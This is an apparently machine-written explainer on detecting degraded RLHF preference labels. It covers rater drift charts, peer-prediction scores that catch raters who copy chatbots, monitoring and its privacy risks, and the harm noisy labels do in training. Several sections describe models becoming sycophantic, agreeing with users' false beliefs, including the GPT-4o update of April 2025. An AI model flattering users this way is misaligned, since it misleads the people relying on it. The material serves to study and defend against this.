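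Alarms take work to investigate, and some turn out to be false. In one year at Mozilla, at least 12.5% of 3,912 groups of alerts were false, and another 31.2% were unresolved. One false group took an engineer about four working days to investigate. The engineers also didn't always agree on what counted as a change. Of the changes they marked, 22% weren't confirmed by any colleague.

None of these studies tested a detector on RLHF preference raters. The mathematics applies to any series of right and wrong answers, and the exam work shows that control charts are practical for human scores. But the delays and false-alarm rates in this section are calculations, and how well they hold for preference raters depends on how much their errors cluster and how often their accuracy changes.

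A developer with old reference-item records can compare detectors by taking a stable stretch of the data, replacing a share of one rater's choices with coin flips from a random date onwards, and counting how many items each detector needs to raise an alarm. It should repeat the test with gradual declines and with the whole pool of raters shifting towards longer answers, because testing only sudden drops would favour the CUSUM. Running the detectors on the unaltered records would show how often they raise an alarm when there is no known change.

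## Testing whether labels carry more than an AI's answer

A rater who starts copying a strong chatbot's answers probably won't trigger any of these alarms, and a text detector can't catch the copying because a label that is just "A" or "B" has no wording to examine.

A few hundred labels from one rater contain evidence of copying, but ordinary agreement scores favour raters who copy the same AI, because their labels match. A better test measures how much two raters agree beyond what the AI's answer explains.

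### Scoring raters against one another

Peer prediction is a family of methods that score people's answers by comparing them with other people's when nobody knows the right answer. The simplest version pays a rater for matching a randomly chosen peer, so raters can earn the maximum by all giving the same answer to everything. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) describes a version called correlated agreement that prevents this. It takes how often two raters match on the same item and subtracts how often they match on different items. Raters who answer "not toxic" to everything always match, on the same comment and on different ones, so they score zero.

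Raters who copy an AI can still score well on this check, because the AI's answer changes from item to item. If the AI picks A half the time, two copiers' labels match 100% of the time on the same pair and 50% of the time on different pairs, and the difference gives a score of 0.50. Two careful raters whose labels match 80% of the time on the same pair would score 0.30.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that the problem is general. In their running example, students grade one another's essays and could judge by length or grammar without reading properly. If a scoring rule uses only the students' grades, and the teacher doesn't know in advance what distribution of grades careful reading would produce, the rule can't guarantee that careful reading earns the most. This is because it can't distinguish careful judgments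 from a feature that everybody can see with little effort. An AI's answer is one such feature, but the developer can obtain it too.

### The method step by step

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, use this to extend correlated agreement:

1. The developer has an AI label the pairs that the raters judged.
2. The developer sorts the pairs into groups by the AI's label.
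3. For each pair a rater judged, the developer picks a random peer who judged the same pair and notes whether the two agree.
4. The developer then picks another pair from the same group that the peer judged, and notes whether the rater's label on the first pair matches the peer's label on this one.
5. The rater's score within a group is the first rate of agreement minus the second. The final score averages the groups, weighted by their share of the pairs.

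For two-way choices, with Z as the AI's label, this gives

$$S = \sum_k P(Z=k)\,\big[P(\text{agree on the same pair} \mid Z=k) - P(\text{agree across pairs} \mid Z=k)\big]$$

The table shows the calculation for the pairs that the AI labeled A. Careful raters also choose A on 70% of these, so their labels on two different pairs match 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

| Two raters | Agree on the same pair | Agree across different pairs | Score |
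|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 80% | 58% | 0.22 |
| Both copy the AI | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One careful, one copies | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Each copies on a random half and is careful on the rest | 80% | 74.5% | 0.055 |

In the last row, the raters' score has fallen by three quarters, but they still agree on 80% of pairs, so a chart of raw agreement would show no change.

On a scale with more than two labels, the developer first has to learn which labels count as agreeing. For example, "A slightly better" and "A much better" count as agreeing if raters give them to the same pair more often than chance would predict.

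### What the method assumes

Zhang and colleagues assume that the items are all of one kind, that the raters are broadly alike, and that a careful rater's judgment and the AI's answer are related only through the truth.

For simple copying, one further condition must hold. After the developer groups the items, two careful raters must still have more in common than either two copiers or a copier and a careful rater do. Simple copying includes raters who judge some items honestly and copy or guess on the rest, as long as they choose at random which items to judge.

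Raters can also form their own view of an item and then blend it with the AI's answer. Any gain from this is ruled out only if the AI labels account for nearly everything that copied labels share with one another and with the truth. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which they don't. Each rater reports "no" only if the rater's own view and the AI's answer are both "no". With one choice of numbers, switching from honest reports to blended ones raises agreement on the same item from 90% to 100% and the score from 0.28 to 0.32.

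The paper calls such strategies complex and unrealistic. That seems too optimistic for preference work, where a rater could easily read both answers and use a chatbot's choice when the two are close. Raters are also unlikely to choose at random which pairs to copy. If both raters in the table's last row copied on the same long pairs, they would score 0.155 instead of 0.055.

### Tests on toxicity and preference labels

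Zhang and colleagues tested the conditions on two datasets. One has 3,459 social media comments, each of which five Mechanical Turk workers labeled as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other is MultiPref, with 10,461 preference pairs. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small versions of Gemma, Mistral and Phi each labeled every item three times. Two rounds of labels represented two copiers, and the third represented the developer's own AI labels.

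The stricter condition, which protects against blending, failed because copied labels stayed correlated with one another even when the developer's labels came from the same model. The weaker condition, that two people's labels have more in common than two copiers' labels, held in 99 of 100 combinations of models and labeling tasks. In all 100, the developer used the same model as at least one copier.

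The exception matters because it involved the strongest model and the preference data. When both the copiers and the developer used GPT-4, two copiers shared 0.256 on the paper's measure of information, while two people shared 0.225. (This measure is twice the score used above. The paper treats the two as equal, which doesn't affect how raters rank.) Copiers can still be detected while they are few, because most of their peers are careful people, with whom they share less information. But on these figures, they would start to outscore careful raters before they made up half the pool.

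To test detection, the researchers replaced some of the original raters with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied an AI, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% gave the dataset's most common label nine times out of ten. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen original rater scores above a randomly chosen cheater on the preference data, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. Dawid–Skene, an older standard method, estimates each rater's error pattern from the labels alone.

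| Model the copiers used | Raw agreement | Correlated agreement | Dawid–Skene | With AI labels taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The new method has a clear advantage only against GPT-4. In the worst tenth of the GPT-4 runs, it scored up to 0.77, while the other methods scored 0.45 or less, ranking cheaters above honest raters. The weaker models probably differed enough from people for the older method to spot raters who copied them as outliers. Current chatbots are far stronger than any of the five models, so the GPT-4 row is probably the best guide to copying today.

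On the toxicity data with GPT-4 copiers, the new method scored between 0.85 and 0.94, only one or two points better than the best alternative. With AI labels for only half the items, it still beat plain correlated agreement in all but one setting.

The simulation made detection easier than it is in practice in one respect, because the copiers' labels came from the same model and prompt as the developer's, whereas real raters write their own prompts. It may also have made detection harder, because it counted all the original raters as honest when some may have used AI.

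### When the developer picks the wrong model

Suppose the raters use a model that the developer didn't think of. Among the pairs that the developer's AI labels A, this other model picks A 75% of the time. Two raters who copy it always agree when they label the same pair, and agree 62.5% of the time when they label different pairs. Their score is the difference, 0.375, which makes them look much better than the careful raters, who score 0.22.

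Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score once for each model people are likely to copy, then keeping the lowest result. Careful people should score well every time, while a copier should score badly at least once. This worked in simulations where copiers chose between two models and the developer had labels from both. The method can still miss someone who copies a model that isn't on the developer's list.

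The paper adds that copying is less of a concern when each cheater uses a different model, because their labels are less alike and ordinary methods can catch the cheaters. That may not hold for strong models. In Schroeder's experiment, GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than either did with unaided people.

### When honest raters score near zero

On the lead question, careful people and a good AI choose the same answer. If every pair were like that, honest raters would agree 100% of the time both on the same pair and across different pairs, so they would score zero. The score measures what people's labels add to the AI's, so a low score alone isn't evidence of dishonesty.

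Matters of taste can cause the same problem, although the method is meant for subjective judgments. In the condolence letter example, people split 60 to 40 on every pair, and the AI picks the more popular letter three times out of four. Two honest raters agree 52% of the time when they judge the same pair and 50.5% of the time when they judge different pairs. The score is therefore 0.015, which nobody could distinguish from zero in practice. The method works best on pairs where careful people mostly agree with each other but often disagree with the AI.

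A shared bias can also produce a high score. If all raters pick the longer answer, and length is unrelated to the AI's choice, they agree 100% of the time on the same pair and 50% of the time on different pairs. Their score of 0.50 is higher than the score for careful judgment. Zhang and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the method could reward errors people share if AI becomes much better than people at a task.

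The score also requires enough pairs that more than one rater has judged. For the careful raters in the example, the standard error is about 0.14 with 20 shared pairs and 0.06 with 100, using one comparison pair for each shared pair. A rater who judges 200 pairs a week, a tenth of them shared, would need five weeks to reach 100 shared pairs. MultiPref is unusually favourable for this test because four raters judged every pair and each rater judged about 180 pairs.

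### Auditing raters or paying them

Researchers designed peer prediction to set people's pay, but experiments give reason for caution about using it that way. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 review, describes a simple game on Mechanical Turk in which players quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than true ones. People with no financial reason to be truthful were more honest. Unlike rating long answers, the game had many rounds and telling the truth took no effort.

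A rater's impression can also be more detailed than the label. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that rules which reward honesty when people have only two impressions to choose between generally fail when impressions vary by degree. Someone who finds an answer borderline may be rewarded more for guessing what others will say than for answering honestly. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, address this problem for rankings and name RLHF as a use, but they tested their payment rule on synthetic data and a dataset of sushi preferences, not on paid raters. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) proposes asking experts to give their own view and predict what less careful people would answer.

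Where trusted answers exist, a simpler scheme than peer prediction may work better. Gao and colleagues studied a scheme that pays raters for matching a trusted evaluator on a random share of items and pays a flat rate on the rest. They proved that it needs fewer trusted evaluations than any applicable peer-prediction method they knew of to make honest effort the best choice. A developer could therefore base pay on reference items and use the AI-adjusted score only to decide which labels to investigate. Neither the payments nor the score would stop a rater from copying an AI that matches the experts.

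### Typing records, timing and browser monitoring

Monitoring software looks for signs of copying in how a rater works, and it can provide strong evidence when the answers are written. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a tool that flagged people on Prolific who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers then checked each flagged answer against the recorded keystrokes and concluded that about 9% of 928 participants had submitted text they hadn't typed.

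A rater enters a preference label with one click, whether or not they copied the choice from a chatbot. Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* advises researchers against using its chatbot checks when a study has no free-text answers or asks people to look things up. Preference tasks often meet both conditions. A separate check for automated agents covers every question type, but it is meant to detect software operating the page, not a person clicking a chatbot's choice. Prolific also advises against using that check in studies that require accessibility tools.

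Browser records are ambiguous for the same reason. A rater who leaves the page may be asking a chatbot for the answer or reading a health agency's advice on lead. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, frequent tab switching identified suspected AI users with 79.9% accuracy, but only 46 of the 199 participants were suspects, so flagging nobody would have been 77% accurate. The researchers also couldn't tell whether suspected users' multiple-choice answers came from AI or from careless clicking.

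Speed is no better as a clue. Suspected AI users in that study took a median of 607 seconds, against 372 for everyone else, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Many researchers treat unusually fast work as a sign of AI use, but that rule would have missed most of these people. Even detailed timing may not prove that a person did the work. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) found several participants whose reaction times resembled computer-simulated data more than human performance. They had only 39 participants, and the resemblance doesn't prove that software produced the responses.

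Browser logs and AI-adjusted scores fail in different cases. If a rater photographs the screen with a phone to get an AI's answer, the browser log won't show it, but the copied labels can still lower the rater's score. Opening ten tabs to check facts looks suspicious in the log but doesn't affect the score unless the research changes the rater's choices.

### False accusations and privacy

Either approach can wrongly flag honest raters. If honest raters' and cheaters' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the 0.85 result for GPT-4 implies that a cut-off that flags 5% of honest raters catches about 43% of cheaters. In a pool of 1,000 raters, 100 of them cheaters, that cut-off would flag about 43 cheaters and 45 honest raters.

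Prolific tells participants that its checks wrongly flag 0.6% of genuine submissions. At that rate, if the errors are independent, someone who makes 100 genuine submissions has a 45% chance of at least one false flag. The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common AI use is. If 20 of 1,000 submissions involve AI and the checks catch them all, they also flag about six of the 980 genuine ones, so nearly a quarter of the flags are wrong.

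Prolific treats a flag as a signal for the researcher to review. It warns participants, may temporarily restrict them after repeated flags, and lets them dispute a rejection. Some researchers act more harshly on weaker evidence. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI use, 39% rejected submissions and 39% blocked workers.

Requiring a pattern of suspicious behaviour can reduce false accusations. *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (2026) recorded copying, right-clicking and leaving the exam window, but set its threshold at five of 25 questions so that isolated events didn't count as systematic behaviour. It still describes the result as a proxy for risk, not verified AI use. A developer could similarly ask a flagged rater to judge new pairs in a supervised session before deciding anything.

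Monitoring also collects more than labels. According to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Puts His AI Company's Employees Under Surveillance*, xAI told staff to install software that tracked web addresses and applications during working hours and took screenshots. The company said this would give it a clearer view of daily tutoring work. It later let staff wait for a company laptop instead of using their own computers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that recording which pages participants visit may break legal or institutional rules.

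Stored records can also leak. *Mercor Data Breach*, a summary by the plaintiffs' law firm Hausfeld, describes a complaint filed in April 2026. The complaint alleges that the data company Mercor held screenshots of workers' personal devices, and that these were among the information potentially exposed in a breach. The Jerusalem Post reported that Mercor denied wrongdoing.

The AI-adjusted score needs only the labels, the raters' identities and an AI's answers to the same pairs. A developer who mainly wants to know whether the dataset is getting worse can track the pool's average score without accusing any rater. The mix of pairs has to stay comparable between batches, because a batch with more questions like the one about lead would lower the average even if every rater were honest.

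## How much harm degraded labels do and what can be repaired

A developer who finds that labels have degraded needs to know how much harm they do. Researchers study this by corrupting a known share of the labels in a preference dataset, training a model on it and testing the model. A moderate number of random errors does limited damage, and some training methods undo part of it. Errors biased in one direction are harder to repair, and training can amplify them.

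### Adding known errors to preference data

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) was an early test of how label errors affect training, using summaries of Reddit posts and chatbot answers. The researchers trained a large "gold" reward model on existing preference data and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller model wrote pairs of answers, the gold model labeled them, and the researchers put errors into 5% to 50% of the labels. They then trained the smaller model on these labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. They measured the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the gold model preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

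When the label error rate was below 30%, raising it by ten points lowered the trained model's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time at 45% error, but at 50%, where the labels contain no information, training made the model worse.

In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly flipped labels in existing preference datasets, adding to any errors already there. In one test, a reward model picked the best of 20 answers from a version of Llama 3.2 3B, and GPT-5 compared that answer with the Llama model's default answer. In another, they trained the Llama model itself with DPO. The table shows win rates for standard training and for a "robust" version designed to tolerate wrong labels.

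| Method and material | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model, chatbot answers | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Robust reward model, chatbot answers | 81.4% | 78.9% | 72.6% |
| Standard reward model, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Robust reward model, summaries | 82.8% | 83.2% | 77.5% |
| Standard DPO, chatbot answers | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Robust DPO, chatbot answers | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% |

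The damage was worse for a smaller model, Qwen 3 1.7B. With 40% of labels flipped, the chatbot answers picked by its standard reward model won only 43.9% of comparisons against the default, while those picked by the robust version won 58.2%.

A chart of reward-model accuracy could miss most of this harm. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that accuracy barely changed until 30–40% of labels were flipped, while the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. This fits the earlier arithmetic, which showed that random flips weaken a preference without reversing it. Developers should therefore chart the reward model's average confidence as well, though confidence also falls when the answers being compared get closer in quality.

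### What a robust objective can correct

Standard training pushes hardest on pairs where the model strongly disagrees with the label. This helps if the model is wrong and does harm if the label is. Wang and colleagues use this loss instead:

$$-\ln\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}, \qquad a=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

Δ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and η is the assumed share of flipped labels. When the chosen answer scores five points lower (Δ = −5), the standard loss pushes on the gap with a strength of 0.99, but the robust loss with η = 0.2 pushes with a strength of only 0.02. When the scores are equal (Δ = 0), the strengths are 0.50 and 0.30.

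In effect, the loss assumes that an intended preference p appears in the labels as (1−η)p + η(1−p), and solves for p. Applying this correction to the earlier example with η = 0.1 shows where it works. Each cell gives the preference for the shorter answer, first in the labels and then after correction.

| Pair | Intended preference | 10% random flips | 10% "always the longer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter answer clearly better | 0.80 | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.72 → 0.775 |
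| Nearly even | 0.52 | 0.516 → 0.52 | 0.468 → 0.46 |
| Longer answer clearly better | 0.20 | 0.26 → 0.20 | 0.18 → 0.10 |

The correction removes random flips exactly. With the length habit, it helps in the first row and makes the other two worse.

The correction also exaggerates preferences in matters of taste. Careful people split 60 to 40 over the condolence letters, but the correction turns that into 67 to 33 with η = 0.2 and 100 to 0 with η = 0.4. Wang and colleagues prove that setting η too high does no harm, but their proof assumes that every pair has a right answer which error-free labels would always favour.

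### Errors that depend on the answers

Real labeling mistakes probably cluster on certain pairs. To simulate this, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a formula in *When Human Preferences Flip* to choose which labels to flip, based on features such as the answers' length and how predictable their text was. The table shows the results for Pythia 1B, a small model, trained with standard DPO. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the trained model ranked correctly.

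| Dataset and measure | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH_Golden, accuracy | 99% | 94% | 84% | 59% |
| HH_Golden, win rate | 87% | 34% | 30% | 27% |
| UltraFeedback, accuracy | 68% | 62% | 59% | 52% |
| UltraFeedback, win rate | 67% | 60% | 56% | 64% |

Neither accuracy nor win rate can substitute for the other as a measure of the harm from degraded labels. On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by five points and win rate by 53 points. On UltraFeedback, accuracy fell almost to chance, while the win rate ended about where it began.

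Xu and colleagues' method estimates the probability that each pair's label has been flipped. It kept the win rate on HH_Golden at 79% with 40% of labels flipped. The test favoured the method because the simulated errors came from the same kind of formula that the method fits.

Their flipping rule also has no direction, because it uses the average length of the two answers and the size of the difference but not which answer is longer. Gao and colleagues found that the amount of error mattered and the type didn't, but they tested only random flips, errors concentrated on close pairs, and random noise in the scores, none of which favours long or flattering answers. None of these experiments compares equal amounts of random and one-directional error, so the argument that one-directional error is worse relies on arithmetic and on research into sycophancy.

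### How training enlarges a shared bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a preference for agreeable answers grows during training. Their prompts contain a user's false belief, and each answer either agrees with it or corrects it. For a policy trained to the idealised optimum, their result implies

$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

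where m<sub>1</sub> is the average of e<sup>r/λ</sup> over the starting model's agreeing answers, m<sub>0</sub> is the same average over its correcting answers, r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model.

In the earlier example, a three-point shift in raters' choices made agreeing answers score 0.12 higher. Suppose agreeing answers have that advantage and are otherwise like the rest. If the model agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time before training, it would do so 45% of the time afterwards with λ = 0.1, and 73% with λ = 0.05.

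The averages m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>0</sub> depend heavily on the highest scores, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even if agreeing answers score lower on average. The rewards themselves depend on the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer, not on how many comparisons lean towards agreement. If raters favour the agreeing answer 55 to 45 in nine comparisons out of ten and reject it 95 to 5 in the tenth, the average log-odds are −0.11, and the reward model gives correcting answers higher rewards on average.

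Shapira and colleagues tested the amplification step on factual questions that contained a wrong suggestion from the user. For each question they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Sampling more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. This is good evidence that the reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers predicts which way optimisation moves a model. The experiment didn't vary the raters, so their role in creating the gap remains theoretical here.

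The general problem is over-optimisation, where training harder against an imperfect reward eventually makes the true result worse. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work that measured this for reward models and later work that found it in methods like DPO. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan's simulation of alignment collapse showed that retraining the reward model on the policy's newest answers doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

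Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops agreement from rising. The developer subtracts λ ln(m<sub>1</sub>/m<sub>0</sub>) from the reward of each agreeing answer. In the example, this amount equals the 0.12 gap. They haven't tested the correction in training. It needs a reliable detector of agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, since people who hold a false belief may prefer answers that share it. A thumbs-up button in a chatbot collects this kind of rating.

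### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave two accounts of the sycophantic GPT-4o update described at the start. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days of the rollback and attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second lists the reward signal from users' clicks, fresher data and changes to memory, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

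The live test couldn't provide an independent check. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those clicks will do well on a test that counts them. Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, but OpenAI later said they weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

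The expert testers came closest to catching the problem, but some were more concerned about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy as a risk but hadn't explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing. Its research on emotional reliance also wasn't yet part of the launch process.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour wasn't meeting its expectations, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) to limit the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours to complete. OpenAI said it would let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests look good, add sycophancy tests to the launch process, and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

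This looks mainly like badly weighted feedback. Neither account reports that users or paid raters had become less careful. Weighting alone could cause the problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 below an honest one, while the click signal scores it 1.0 above. With 20% of the weight on clicks and the rest on the main reward, the honest answer scores 0.2 higher overall, but with 40% on clicks, the flattering one scores 0.1 higher, even though the clicks are the same. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

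The effect on the policy is the same as if a growing share of raters had started to reward flattery. But hidden reference items would have missed the problem, because every paid rater would have performed normally on them. A developer therefore also has to score the expert-labeled pairs with the combined reward and check which answer in each pair scores higher.

### Dating the change and re-rating a sample

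OpenAI knew when its update had gone out and had an earlier version to restore, but a decline in a rater pool has no recorded start date. A CUSUM chart gives an estimate of that date, which is the last point before the alarm when the sum was zero. With the earlier figures, a rater whose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% judges about 75 reference items before the alarm. If ten of the 200 pairs that the rater sees each week are reference items, the rater produces about 1,500 labels in that time.

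The developer should set aside the suspect labels without deleting them, include labels from shortly before the estimated date of the change, and list every reward model and policy trained on any of them. Rested raters or experts should then judge a random sample of these labels again. They should also rejudge a control sample from before the change, because people reverse many close choices even when nothing is wrong.

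Developers can use a sample to measure the damage to a batch, but not to repair every pair in it. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate that it takes 97 ratings of a single pair to estimate an evenly split preference to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. With 400 pairs judged once each, a developer can estimate the batch's reversal rate to within about five percentage points.

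The direction of the reversals also matters. Suppose 60 of 400 choices change on re-rating. If 30 of those 60 original choices favoured the longer answer and 30 the shorter, the errors look random with respect to length. If 50 favoured the longer answer and 10 the shorter, the split would be very unlikely by chance and suggests a habit of favouring longer answers, provided the control sample doesn't show the same imbalance.

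### Discarding good labels or keeping bad ones

Randomly damaged labels are still useful. When either response in a pair is about equally likely to be preferred, labels with an extra flip rate e carry about (1−2e)² as much information as clean ones. So 10,000 labels with 10% extra flips are worth about 6,400 clean labels, and with 20% they are worth about 3,600. Throwing them away makes sense only if the developer can replace them cheaply or has plenty of others. More data can't correct a shared bias, but the developer can remove only the kind of pairs it affects, such as those whose responses differ greatly in length, and keep the rest.

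Filtering individual pairs is harder. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs with a large gap in quality. This helped when the errors were mostly in close pairs, even though a threshold of 0.8 removed over half the data. It didn't help against purely random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. A threshold of 0.99 hurt in every case because too little data remained. They also measured the gap with the gold model, which a real developer doesn't have.

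Lin and colleagues kept only the pairs with a large gap between the reward model's scores, and found that better data could offset or outweigh the loss of quantity. They also had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. Its verdicts matched the original labels 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, and less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest. But a reward model trained on biased labels will have large gaps where the bias is strongest, so this filter could keep the worst pairs. It also removes pairs where the choice is a close question of taste.

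Another option is to reverse suspicious labels. *RLTHF* (2025) reports reversing the 20–25% of human labels that conflicted with a model's predictions in two public datasets, after which DPO produced a better model than it did with the original labels. That suggests the reversals corrected more mistakes than they introduced. Reversing labels is risky when many raters share a bias, because a model trained on their labels will tend to conflict with the raters who don't share it.

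### Estimating each rater's accuracy over time

If only some raters got worse, or raters got worse only in some weeks, the developer can give the affected labels less weight. Many methods for combining labels assign each rater a single fixed accuracy, which is too high for the rater's bad weeks and too low for the good ones.

*A Light-Weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that updates a rater's estimated accuracy after every task. The estimate is slow to reflect a recent decline because it is essentially the share of all tasks so far on which the rater matched the weighted majority. A rater who gets 950 of the first 1,000 tasks right and then drops to 70% for the next 200 still has an estimate of 91%. A developer would need to count recent tasks more heavily, as in the weighted averages used for alarms.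 Comparing raters with the majority also doesn't reveal a bias that most of them share.

Tu and colleagues tie accuracy to the attention curve described earlier and use the curve's peak to estimate how many tasks suit an ordinary worker. They use a flat curve for spammers. A curve with a single peak can't represent someone who takes a break and recovers, like the CIFAR-10H rater who had one bad stretch.

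For preference data, where most pairs get only one label, a developer could combine such estimates with the robust loss. A rater's labels from a bad week might get η = 0.3 and the same rater's earlier labels η = 0.05. This would correct for careless errors but not for a rater's new preference for long answers.

### Routing work as accuracy changes

Accuracy estimates can also prevent damage when they are used to choose who judges the next item. Mou and colleagues built a system in which a model either answers or passes the item to a human expert. Such systems usually learn one rule for all times of day, but theirs also considers the expert's recent record, so it sends fewer items to someone whose accuracy is falling.

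They tested it on three tasks with simulated experts. In the photograph task, the simulated accuracy followed the curves of three real CIFAR-10H raters.

| Task and expert | Fixed rule | With recent record |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, three raters | 90.4%, 91.5%, 93.9% | 93.7%, 93.7%, 94.8% |
| Hate speech, steady decline | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Hate speech, warm-up then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Hate speech, improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |

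On chest X-rays, the average score for ranking scans with a finding above those without rose from 0.79 to 0.84 for general patients and from 0.77 to 0.81 for emergency patients. Mou and colleagues had exaggerated the radiologists' decline in these tests to make the methods easier to tell apart.

They also replayed 200 real answers from each of the three photograph raters. The gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, close to the simulated ones, though the smallest could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from learning the typical pattern in advance. In the photograph simulation, withholding all feedback on the expert's correctness reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern seen in training.

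This system needs correct answers for training and a model good enough to take over, and preference work has neither. On questions of taste, giving a tired rater's pairs to a model would also put AI labels in the dataset, which the developer would have to mark. Sending those pairs to a rested person avoids this. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that stops consulting someone can't detect when that person recovers.

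### Retraining and comparing

To find out whether a repair worked, the developer can train several reward models that differ only in what happens to the suspect labels.

| Training data | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| All labels as they stand | Baseline |
| Suspect labels removed | Tests removal |
| An equal number of other labels removed at random | Separates the effect of having less data |
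| Suspect labels re-rated or given less weight | Tests whether repair beats removal |

All of them need the same test set, labeled by experts or rested raters outside the suspect channel. Held-out labels from the degraded weeks would favour a model that had learned the errors in them. Evaluators should also split the test results by length, tone and topic, since an average can hide a remaining bias.

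Repairing the reward model doesn't by itself repair the policy. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, training multiplies the odds the policy starts with. If biased training has raised agreement with false beliefs from 20% to 45%, and the repaired reward is neutral about agreement, further training that starts from the damaged policy and penalises movement away from it leaves agreement at 45%. The developer has to return to a policy from before the change or actively reward correction. This is a strong reason to keep old checkpoints and a record of the labels used to train each one.

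### Paying raters for quality

Repair is expensive, so a developer may prefer to pay for careful work from the start. Liu and colleagues, whose model of a partly careful rater appeared in the section on agreement, also studied rater pay. In their analysis, a company can't see how carefully a rater works, only the results of a limited number of checks, which can compare the rater's choices with an expert's or with the rater's own earlier ones. They argue that comparing raters with themselves can work better for preferences, because careful people can disagree.

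One contract pays a fixed bonus if the checked score passes a threshold, and another raises pay in proportion to the score. Both leave the company somewhat worse off than if it could observe quality perfectly, but the shortfall shrinks faster with proportional pay as the number of checks grows. For n checks, it falls roughly as 1/√(n log n) with the bonus and as 1/n with proportional pay, and no other contract improves on the second rate. Going from 100 to 400 checks would cut the shortfall to about 44% of its original size with the bonus and to 25% with proportional pay. These rates don't determine how large the shortfall is to begin with.

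The result assumes that raters adjust their effort to the contract. In Hata and colleagues' experiment, a stricter pass mark changed who stayed but had no detectable effect on accuracy. If pay is based on self-consistency, a rater could also earn the maximum by always picking the longer answer. A safer scheme would add some expert-labeled pairs in which the longer answer is wrong.
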